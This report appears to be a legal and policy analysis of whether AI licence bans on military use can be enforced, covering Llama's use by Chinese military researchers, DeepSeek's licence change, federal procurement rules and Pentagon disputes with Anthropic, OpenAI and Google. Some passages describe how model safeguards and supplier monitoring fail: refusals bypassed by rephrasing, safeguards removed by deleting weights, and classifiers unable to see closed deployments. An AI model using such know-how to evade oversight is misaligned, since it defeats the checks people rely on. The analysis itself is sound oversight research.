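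The trial court treated the licence terms as covenants, which left Jacobsen with only a contract claim. He wanted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct while the case continued. Courts in that part of the country presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases but not in contract cases, and the trial court refused the order. The appeals court read the terms as conditions, noting that the licence itself called them conditions and that "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California law. It also rejected Katzer's argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the program away. A free program can still build its author's reputation and attract improvements from other people. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider the injunction.

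*Jacobsen* helps developers of open-weight models because it established that a free public licence can have legal force, and it suggests how to draft one. But nobody in the case disputed that Jacobsen owned the copyright, because people had written the code. The terms also governed copying and distribution, which are the core of copyright, while a military ban governs what someone does with a copy. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which requires a connection between the broken condition and the owner's rights under copyright law. A court might well find no such connection in a ban on using a model to select targets, and treat the ban as a covenant even if the licence calls it a condition.

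### Why the clauses may fail in court

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American courts would enforce most restrictions on AI models. They first question whether copyright protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that an automated training process sets. The US Copyright Office requires a human author and generally refuses to register material that an AI system produces from a prompt alone, because the user does not control how the system carries out the instruction. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights, since developers choose the data and the training method but not the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights may be nothing more than a procedure or method.

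A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people do not normally write it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something people did write. They are also sceptical of the developer's other possible claims, because developers usually don't own their training data and select much of it automatically. The developer probably does own the software supplied with the model, but users can easily run the weights with different software. All this is a well-argued prediction about how courts will rule.

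Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, and a contract needs agreement. American courts usually enforce online terms if the website gives reasonable notice of them. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, which counts as agreement. But people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those may not have agreed to anything.

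Federal copyright law can also override a contract, a doctrine called *pre-emption*. It applies when a claim under state law, including contract law, would create something equivalent to copyright or would undermine the federal system. The courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so courts can enforce it.
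- In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics. The court reasoned that Genius was trying to control reproduction, which is the business of copyright law.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California ruled that a social media company could not use standard terms imposed on millions of people to create a "private copyright system".

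Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against building competing models to be the most vulnerable to pre-emption. Responsible-use clauses are more likely to survive because they regulate conduct, especially when they are specific and far removed from copying. A clear ban on using a model to select targets fits that description well, so pre-emption seems to be a weaker objection to military bans than to most other terms in these licences.

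Privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties, is a more serious problem. If one user accepts the licence and passes the weights to another, the second user has no contract with the developer, though copyright would bind them anyway. Flow-down clauses, which require each user to pass on the terms, are supposed to close this gap, but they work only if every user in the chain complies. The developer may have a claim against the person who dropped the terms, but that is little help if that person can't pay damages and the second user is an army.

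Finally, a developer that wins may not get much. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a developer that gave its model away has no unpaid fee to claim. Harm to its reputation may be real but is hard to value in money. A court order to stop the use would be worth more, but such orders are harder to get quickly in a contract case, as the trial court's decision in *Jacobsen* illustrates. Anti-hacking law is not an easy substitute. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person with lawful access to a computer system does not commit an offence under the main federal statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose, and the developer of an open-weight model has handed over the whole model.

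The most important of these objections concerns whether the developer owns copyright in the weights. If a court decided that copyright protects weights, the developer could act against people who never accepted its terms, and it would have better remedies, at least where the ban counted as a condition of the licence. Without copyright protection, each of the other problems becomes harder to avoid.

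### Deterrence without lawsuits

Contractor and colleagues argue that use restrictions can also work without a lawsuit. Many corporations, including ones that deploy high-risk AI, have lawyers review the licence of any software before engineers may use it. A company that finds a use restriction will often comply or choose another model to avoid the risk of expensive litigation, so the clause can work even if a court would have refused to enforce it.

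Henderson and Lemley agree that terms may influence corporate users who want to avoid a long dispute, and they cite research in which people felt bound by contracts that the law might not enforce. But they worry that the terms deter the wrong people. Careful researchers may avoid testing a model's safety for fear of breaching its licence, while someone who means harm ignores it. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, since a company's terms may not match the public interest.

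The deterrence argument implies that licences will affect some military users much more than others. A large American defence contractor has a legal department and assets that a court can reach. A military research institute in a rival country has little to fear from an American licence. Government agencies in the developer's own country fall in between, because they may respect a licence as a matter of policy but have more legal protection from lawsuits than companies do.

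The threat to sue also becomes less convincing if nobody ever sues. In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, despite clear evidence of misuse. People had used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which almost all the licences prohibit. The San Francisco City Attorney sued some of the website operators responsible, but the developers did not. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described the clauses as untested in court. No developer of an open-weight model appears to have sued over a use restriction since then, although a private settlement would leave little public trace.

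Developers have a reason not to sue besides the weakness of their claims. Many of them trained their models on material collected from websites whose terms forbid such collection. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly would be helping those websites to sue it. The absence of lawsuits therefore does not prove that the clauses are void, but users who ignore them have so far run little legal risk.

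### Llama and the Chinese military

In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley write that the company eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

The Llama 2 licence of July 2023 came with an acceptable use policy that prohibited military uses. When a US federal agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited this policy as a safeguard, saying that it "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

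On November 1, 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that leading research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military, had built a tool on Llama for potential military applications. The report drew on academic papers. In one of them, published in June 2024, six researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had adapted to hold conversations and answer questions on military subjects. Two of the institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The paper shows that the researchers built a military tool, but not that any unit used it in operations.

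Reports differ about which Llama model the researchers used. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* names Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. The difference could matter legally, because if the researchers used the first version, they may have taken it from one of the unofficial copies that Meta had failed to remove, and may never have accepted any terms.

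Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and against its policy. It also argued that a single outdated version of Llama mattered little next to China's own spending on AI. Both statements may be true, but neither gave the researchers a reason to stop, and Meta does not appear to have taken legal action. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that anyone could keep China out, saying "No, I don't see how you can" (quoted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*).

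A few days later Meta made an exception to its ban so that US government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists this among cases in which Western companies appear to have ignored their ethical principles. An arrangement involving government agencies and contractors probably took more than a few days to prepare, so the exception may not have been a response to the Reuters report, although the timing suggests it was.

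The original policy banned a type of use regardless of the user, but the exception made the ban depend on who the user was. The same task, such as summarising intelligence reports, was now acceptable for the American military and forbidden to the Chinese one. A company can defend that position by appealing to national loyalty or by arguing that its country should not be the only one to go without, but it cannot easily defend it by arguing that the model is too unreliable or too dangerous for military work.

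The exception also gives some support to Contractor and colleagues. If American agencies and contractors had been ignoring the ban, they would have had little need for permission. Some of them probably took the licence seriously, although Meta may also have wanted to advertise its support for the government. But this means Meta lifted the ban for the users most likely to obey it and kept it for foreign militaries, which it had the least power to stop.

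### DeepSeek and the MIT licence

The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped all its use restrictions in January 2025, when it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence that does not limit what the model is used for. The licence on its early models, up to and including the original release of DeepSeek V3, contained behavioural-use clauses, one of which barred military use.

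DeepSeek's models have since appeared in Chinese military procurement documents. A procurement notice is evidence that a military unit wants to buy something, but not that it received a working system or how it used one. The name "DeepSeek" also doesn't identify the version. But if the military uses R1 or another model under the MIT licence, that use does not breach the licence. The earlier clause still applies to copies of the earlier models, but a buyer has little reason to choose those when a newer one is available without restrictions.

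DeepSeek's reasons for changing its licence are unclear, and the change alone does not show that the company meant to help the military. Permissive licences attract developers, and other organisations have made similar switches for ordinary reasons. McDuff and colleagues note that the Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under an ImpACT licence, one of the few types that restrict military use. It later moved Dolma to an open licence so that it could release models trained on the data as open source. Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open one and back again. McDuff and colleagues take such changes as a sign that developers care about how people use their models but are unsure what restrictive clauses achieve.

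Meta kept its ban on the Chinese military but could not enforce it. DeepSeek removed its military-use clause. With the clause in place, it might have had more practical ways than Meta to find out about a Chinese user, but as a Chinese company it would have had obvious difficulty suing its own country's armed forces.

### What tracking tools could detect

A developer cannot enforce a clause without knowing that someone has broken it. Contractor and colleagues suggested in 2022 that licences could require annual audits or regular reports from users. That is feasible with a few known customers, but hardly with thousands of strangers who have downloaded a model. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking" and urgently needed. A company that hosts its own model can examine some of the traffic, but the developer of an open-weight model receives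 no information from copies running elsewhere.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code | That a project includes a restricted model or program | Private code, and the purpose of the project |
| Fingerprinting a model | That one model derives from another | Models that the developer cannot examine or query |
| Watermarking outputs | That a particular model produced a text or image | Outputs that never become public |
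| Public complaints | A suspected misuse, including its purpose | Misuse that no outsider or insider reports |

McDuff and colleagues discuss all four methods and acknowledge that the main difficulty is detecting how someone uses a model. Fingerprinting and watermarking were designed to establish where a model or its output came from. A fingerprint could prove that a defence laboratory's chatbot derives from Llama, but it would be the same whether the laboratory used the chatbot to plan attacks or to answer questions about pensions. Proof of who the user is might be enough under a licence that bans all military use, but it would not be enough under a narrower ban, such as one on selecting targets.

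Secrecy limits these tools further. A developer generally needs to query the suspected model or inspect its weights to check a fingerprint, and a military can prevent both by running the model on a closed network. The developer also can't detect a watermark in a list of proposed targets if it never sees the list. Public reporting has been more effective so far. Journalists learned about ChatBIT because its creators published a paper, and about the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek because military units published procurement notices. A military that wanted to hide its use of a model could stop publishing such documents.

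McDuff and colleagues expect that, without better tracking, some developers will try to make their models perform badly in forbidden fields. Developers would then not need to detect breaches, but users can alter an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards. Researchers are working on ways to make the developer's change harder to reverse, but a military with skilled engineers and plenty of computing power is the kind of user most likely to undo it.

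## Enforcing a supplier's terms against a government

A supplier with a signed contract and good evidence of a breach may still be unable to stop the US government from using its model. Federal procurement rules generally leave a use restriction in the contract but remove most of the usual ways to enforce it, such as suspending the service or seeking an injunction. That leaves the supplier mainly with a claim for money.

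### What happens to the standard terms

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025. It requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, as long as that licence is "consistent with Federal law" and meets the government's needs. In March 2026 this rule was still codified under its old number, in FAR's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), but it is numbered 12.107 in the rewritten text, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026) has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. The council proposed a permanent version in September and took comments until October 19, but set no date for finishing it, according to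 the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, the DFARS, favours the supplier even more clearly. As codified in May 2026, its *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* (2026) gives the government "only the rights specified in the license" and requires it to negotiate if it needs more. So the supplier's usual licence, including any list of forbidden uses, is the starting point even for the military. An agency that objects to the list can refuse the licence before it buys, but nothing in these rules lets it accept the licence and then ignore parts of it.

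Other rules do strike out particular terms automatically. For example, many software agreements require the customer to cover the vendor's legal losses. Federal officials cannot promise this, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. FAR's *52.232-39 Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013) makes such a promise unenforceable against the government.

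The General Services Administration (GSA) goes much further in its own contracts. Its clause for commercial purchases, *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), rewrites the supplier's agreement. A nearly identical clause, *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements* (2026), covers other kinds of contract.

| Term in the supplier's agreement | Effect of the GSA clause |
|---|---|
| Supplier may suspend access after a breach | Supplier must keep performing and file a claim, unless the government contract allows suspension |
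| Supplier may seek an injunction | Only where a statute explicitly provides for one |
| Supplier may change its terms at any time | Supplier may make minor changes; a change to the government's rights needs both parties' agreement |
| Supplier may audit the customer | Supplier pays for the audit, and the agency can dispute any resulting charge |
| State law and private arbitration apply | Federal law applies, with no binding arbitration unless agency guidance authorises it |
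| Customer may not use the product for certain purposes | The clause does not mention this |

A ban on weapons or surveillance would therefore remain in the contract. But a company that believed an agency was using its model to profile protesters would have to keep the model running while it pursued a claim. It also couldn't ban an unforeseen use by updating its online policy, because that would change the government's rights. The company's main option is to negotiate a right of suspension into the government contract, which the clause permits.

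When a usage policy conflicts with another part of the contract, the order of precedence decides which term applies. BSA, a software trade association, says that only one other FAR clause currently outranks commercial licence terms, and objects that the proposed rewrite would put an unspecified set of other clauses above them. The EPA, the federal environmental agency, has raised the opposite concern, that an unclear order of precedence might let a supplier's agreement override a federal contract. BSA is concerned about intellectual property, but the same change could weaken use restrictions. If an "any lawful use" term ranked above the licence, it would override a conflicting usage policy without any negotiation over the policy's wording.

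### Who can end the contract

Federal contracts usually allow *termination for convenience*, where the agency ends the deal without alleging fault. One standard version lets a contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, do this "when it is in the Government's interest" (Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Services) (Short Form)* (2016)). The government pays for the work already done and, in commercial contracts, for reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the remaining work.

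The supplier normally has no matching right. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until its claim is resolved. This requirement is rare in contracts between companies, but 41 U.S.C. 7103(g) expressly allows it. A supplier that stopped work would probably be in breach itself, and the stoppage would go into the past-performance record that officials consult when they award later contracts.

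This imbalance makes sense because a shell manufacturer that could halt deliveries in wartime over an unpaid invoice would have far too much power over the army. The rule works less well when the parties disagree about what the army may do with a product, since that use may end long before a court decides the dispute.

The agreements that the Pentagon signed with four AI developers in 2025 are "other transactions", and they are exempt from most of these rules, including the Contract Disputes Act, which governs ordinary contract claims. Congress allows the Pentagon to use such agreements for research and prototypes (10 U.S.C. 4021 and 4022). A supplier negotiating one can ask for a right to suspend service if the customer violates a stated restriction.

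But the supplier also loses the protections that ordinary contracts provide by default, including the rule on customary licences, and has only the rights it negotiated. The law is not entirely settled on which court would hear a claim for breach of such an agreement. And a successful prototype can lead to a production contract under the ordinary rules, which would bring back the standard clauses. A developer that negotiated good terms for its prototype might then have to negotiate them again, when the agency depends on the model but has also learned how to use it.

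### What a supplier can claim

Under an ordinary contract, a supplier that alleges a breach first submits a claim to the contracting officer. If the officer rejects it, the supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Both mainly award money, and an agency that pays the full price but uses a model for a forbidden purpose may have caused no loss that a court can easily measure.

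These claims also require privity, a direct contract with the government, which many AI developers lack. A developer whose model reaches an agency through a prime contractor or reseller, as Claude reached the Pentagon, usually has to persuade that company to bring the claim on its behalf. The company may well refuse, because the agency is its customer.

Some developers have tried to get around this. In *Avue Technologies v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2024), a software developer that had sold subscriptions to a federal agency through a reseller argued that its own licence agreement was a contract with the agency. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal contract cases, held that the allegation was plausible enough for the contract board to hear the case, but left the board to decide whether it was correct. GSA's clause gives such developers some support, because it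 describes the licence as "part of a contract between the commercial supplier and the U.S. Government". But where a reseller holds the contract, the parties can still argue about who the "commercial supplier" is.

A developer can bring a copyright claim against the government without having a contract with it. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), a copyright owner can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". This is the owner's only remedy, so the court cannot order the government to stop using the work. The same limit applies when a contractor infringes copyright on behalf of the government and with its authorisation or consent, so a developer can't get an injunction by suing the prime contractor instead.

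For AI models, even compensation is uncertain. It is doubtful that copyright protects a model's weights, and an agency that sends prompts to a model on someone else's servers does not copy them. The developer would have a stronger case if the agency installed unauthorised copies on its own network.

Secrecy can also prevent a court from deciding a claim. The government can invoke the *state secrets privilege* to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) concerned the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991 because the contractors had fallen behind. The contractors argued that the government had contributed to the delay by not sharing what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not test that defence without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court did not let the government use the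 lawsuit to recover about $1.35 billion it had paid, or let the contractors recover the losses they claimed.

Leaving both sides where they were was fairly even-handed in a dispute over money, but it would favour the government in a dispute over a classified use of AI, because the use could continue.

Anthropic won a court order against the Pentagon in 2026 by arguing that a supply-chain-risk designation was unlawful government action, not by enforcing its usage policy. Courts have wider power to block an official act that breaks a statute or the Constitution than to stop the government from breaching a contract.

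### Bitmanagement v. United States

A dispute between the US Navy and a small German company, Bitmanagement, shows what these remedies can be worth. Bitmanagement made BS Contact Geo, a program for displaying three-dimensional scenes. The Navy bought a little over a hundred licences through a reseller, so the two had no direct contract.

In 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its network, eventually on more than 429,000 computers. Bitmanagement knew about the plan and cooperated, expecting the Navy to use a separate tracking program that would count users and limit how many could run the software at once. The Navy failed to set up the tracking properly, and Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 for about $596 million.

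The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the Navy in 2019, finding that Bitmanagement had allowed the copying through its conduct. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that Bitmanagement had given an implied licence, but held that the licence depended on the tracking. The Navy had not met that condition, so the copies infringed copyright. The same distinction between a condition and a promise decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in the copyright owner's favour.

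In 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded Bitmanagement $154,400, or about one dollar for every $3,900 the company had originally claimed. The court estimated the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated before the copying began. It based that price on actual use, and only a few hundred people had used the program. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, eight and a half years after the company sued.

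The size of the award partly reflects how little the Navy used the software. A court would presumably put a much higher value on a model that thousands of analysts used every day. In most other ways, Bitmanagement had an easier case than an AI developer would. People had written its code, so nobody doubted that copyright covered it. The program was not secret, its copies could be counted, and its licences had a market price.

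A ban on military use has no such price. To value a breach in the same way, a court would have to ask what the Pentagon would have paid for permission to use a model in mass surveillance, even though the developer was unwilling to sell it. The court could still choose a figure, but damages would not give the developer what it had bargained for, which was that the model would not be used this way.

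### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" requirement

The Pentagon would prefer contracts without such restrictions. On January 9, 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises. The strategy memorandum gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*. A post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, interprets the memorandum as allowing no usage-policy limits beyond those set by statute. The Pentagon had not published the new contract language when the post appeared.

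The memorandum is an order to officials that commits the Pentagon's negotiators to one position on the most important term. It does not bind suppliers or by itself change a signed contract, and the Pentagon must still negotiate for rights beyond the usual licence. A later secretary could also withdraw it without asking Congress. But for a supplier that wants the Pentagon's business, the memorandum may have almost the same effect as a change in the law.

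The Pentagon argues that elected officials, who, unlike vendors, answer to voters, should decide the limits of lawful military operations. Most voters will never see the contract in which a company sets its limits. President Trump made the Pentagon's case in February, when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

The Pentagon also has practical reasons to worry about the terms it accepts. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The office found that the Army and Air Force had trouble changing how they maintained several weapon systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they lacked rights to the technical data. Weapons can stay in service for decades, so officials who give up rights when they buy them may limit what commanders can do much later.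 A strict usage policy could similarly limit what commanders can do with an AI system.

Four technology trade associations argued that buying on a supplier's terms is ordinary procurement in an April 2026 court filing supporting Anthropic, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They pointed out that since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, to save time and development costs. A related statute, 41 U.S.C. 3307, favours commercial terms. It limits the clauses the government can add mainly to those that implement a law or executive order, or that fit standard commercial practice. Many of the associations' members sell to the Pentagon on commercial terms, much as Anthropic did.

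The associations represent companies that benefit from this system, but they describe the statutes correctly. They show that supplier terms are normal in general. These terms usually protect the supplier's revenue and intellectual property, for example by limiting the number of users or forbidding a customer to copy the code. Terms about whom the military may watch or attack are much less common, and the Pentagon has a fair point that experience with the usual terms doesn't settle questions about these.

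Still, the Pentagon is free to refuse a product if the licence doesn't suit it, or to pay more for wider rights, as the problem with aircraft data suggests it should have done earlier. In January it was entitled to make "any lawful use" a condition of buying, and Anthropic was entitled to refuse that condition. How far the government may punish a supplier for refusing is a harder legal question.

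### The draft clause for all agencies

GSA proposed a similar rule for agencies across the government. It released the draft on March 6, 2026 as clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", and took comments until April 3 (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, 2026). Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the new rights the draft would have given the government over suppliers' AI systems. The most important was an irrevocable licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose.

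JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors Advanced Notice* warned that the draft clause would also take precedence over the AI service provider's own terms. A reseller that offered Claude to an agency would have been promising uses that Anthropic's policy forbade, so it would have had to get Anthropic's agreement or leave Claude out of its offer.

GSA released the draft a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the dispute as the background to the draft. But the clause was dated February 2026, so GSA may have begun work on it before the final break.

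Contractors objected to the draft, and GSA published a much-changed version on June 17. The new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models, and the text focuses more on how suppliers handle government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version moves away from the sweeping licence. The new version also requires the government to give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

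GSA planned a public listening session for July 14. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it. Even a final version would mainly govern purchases through GSA, so it would not replace the terms the Pentagon negotiates for itself. The retreat does suggest that suppliers have more influence when they object together to a public draft than when one resists a large customer alone.

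### What Congress has enacted

An "any lawful use" term permits less whenever Congress outlaws a use, but Congress has done little of this so far. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 included only a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The latest act, for fiscal year 2026, became law in December 2025. It includes a provision on notifying Congress of autonomous-weapon waivers and requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems. The DeepSeek provision restricts whose AI the Pentagon may use but not how it may use it. The act contains no general ban on weapons that select their own targets, or on using AI to analyse Americans' data that an agency has bought. It also directs the Pentagon to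 use more commercial technology, as TechNet and the other associations note, and commercial products generally come with their makers' terms.

The Senate committee's draft for the following year would put the Pentagon's human-judgment standard into law, but Congress had not finished that bill in late October 2026. Advocacy groups want more specific rules. In April, Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was promoting a "five-second rule", meant to give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI system's output before acting on it. The group argues that an operator without that time becomes a rubber stamp. Five seconds is very little time to check a target, but a statutory minimum would apply to every supplier's model, and the Pentagon could not remove it by changing vendors or revising a directive.

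Congress has come closer to acting on surveillance. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying much of the personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired at the end of that Congress. If it had become law, the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location data would probably have been illegal, and an "any lawful use" contract would then not have covered analyzing that data.

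## What the supplier can see

A supplier cannot sue over a breach, or complain about it, until it learns of it. What it can learn depends mainly on whose computers run the model and who operates the filters around it. On its own commercial service, a supplier can usually read what customers type and can switch the service off. Once a government installs the model on a closed network, the supplier may see nothing. On a classified cloud that it helps to run, the supplier should see something in between, but the public has little evidence of this beyond the supplier's own statements.

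| | Supplier's own commercial service | Government cloud, as OpenAI describes its deal | Closed network, as the California court described Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | Usually the supplier | Not public | Presumably the Pentagon or its contractors |
| Who can read prompts | Usually the supplier | OpenAI's classifiers examine them; which people can read them is not public | Not Anthropic |
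| Who can change the filters | The supplier | OpenAI | Not Anthropic, except by supplying a new model |
| Who can stop the service | The supplier | OpenAI can end the contract after a breach; whether it can switch off the model is not public | Not Anthropic |

### On the supplier's own servers

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. In February Anthropic had said it had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The company caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they don't show how many others it missed.

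Anthropic can also stop its commercial service. In June 2026 the White House ordered that no foreign national use two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company paused both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic probably included Americans in the pause because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. Even a supplier that can read every prompt may not know who is writing it or on whose behalf.

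Some business customers also negotiate limits on what the supplier stores, and when a customer uses the model through another company's cloud, the logs may stay with that company rather than the supplier.

Anthropic could notice an adversary trying to use Claude against the US Navy, but it had no comparable view of the American side in the same war. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification", intelligence assessments and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

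### Claude on classified networks

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public description of a closed deployment. Anthropic's only role in putting Claude on Pentagon systems is to deliver a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so only the contract limits military use.

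The installed model does not change with use. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon installs when it chooses. Before each new version goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test it with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, although it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

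Claude Gov's monitor produces risk scores that might point to a breach of Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic cannot read them.

Much of this evidence comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The company had a strong reason to stress how little access it had, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them. But the government had just as strong a reason to prove the company wrong, and it controlled the systems.

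Instead, the government changed its argument. On March 17 the Pentagon's Emil Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". A sworn statement that a well-informed opponent chose not to contest is about the best evidence an outsider can hope for on this point.

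These facts helped Anthropic in court, but they also show that it could not police its own ban. In February a source had told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). A spokesperson added that Anthropic worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. Since the company could not see the prompts, its confidence must have rested largely on what the partners and the Pentagon told it.

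Refusals trained into the model don't alert Anthropic either. An analyst on a closed network who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or try another company's model without Anthropic knowing.

### OpenAI's safety stack and Google's filters

OpenAI claims to see much more. It says its deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly because it will run and update its own classifiers. It also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company contrasts this with rivals that relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Anthropic's position.

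Running a model in the cloud does not by itself let the supplier see anything, though OpenAI puts a lot of weight on its deployment being limited to the cloud. Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's software, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, and Anthropic could not see the prompts there. OpenAI's arrangement would differ because OpenAI itself operates the software around the model.

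Even then, verification takes several steps. A classifier has to recognise a suspicious prompt or answer. A record of it has to reach an OpenAI employee who has permission to know about that particular programme, because a security clearance does not give access to every secret project. The employee has to understand the work well enough to judge whether it breaks the contract, then report it to someone at OpenAI with the authority to act, although many of the company's executives may lack the clearance to hear the details. If any of these steps fails, OpenAI cannot verify compliance, though its filter may still block some requests.

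OpenAI has not said publicly how these steps work. The Intercept noted that the company had not explained what its safety stack is, or how its experts could oversee an organisation with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Altman reportedly told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract. OpenAI might still see a breach under that arrangement, but it is less clear what the company could do about one short of ending the deal.

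Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence without details. The Pentagon's own position is a better reason for doubt. In March it told the California court that Anthropic's access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would create an unacceptable risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. It would be odd if the Pentagon had agreed, a few weeks earlier, to give another AI company continuing access to prompts on classified systems. OpenAI's staff may see less than its announcement suggests. Or the Pentagon may have objected only to Anthropic having access, which would fit its later argument that it could no longer trust the company.

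Google's position looks weaker. Even if it runs the filters, the Pentagon can have them loosened, because the contract requires Google to help adjust them on request, according to eWeek. Google might learn from such a request roughly what kind of work a filter was blocking, but not what the military did next. More than 600 Google employees warned in a letter opposing the deal that the company would no longer be able to monitor its AI once it entered a classified environment.

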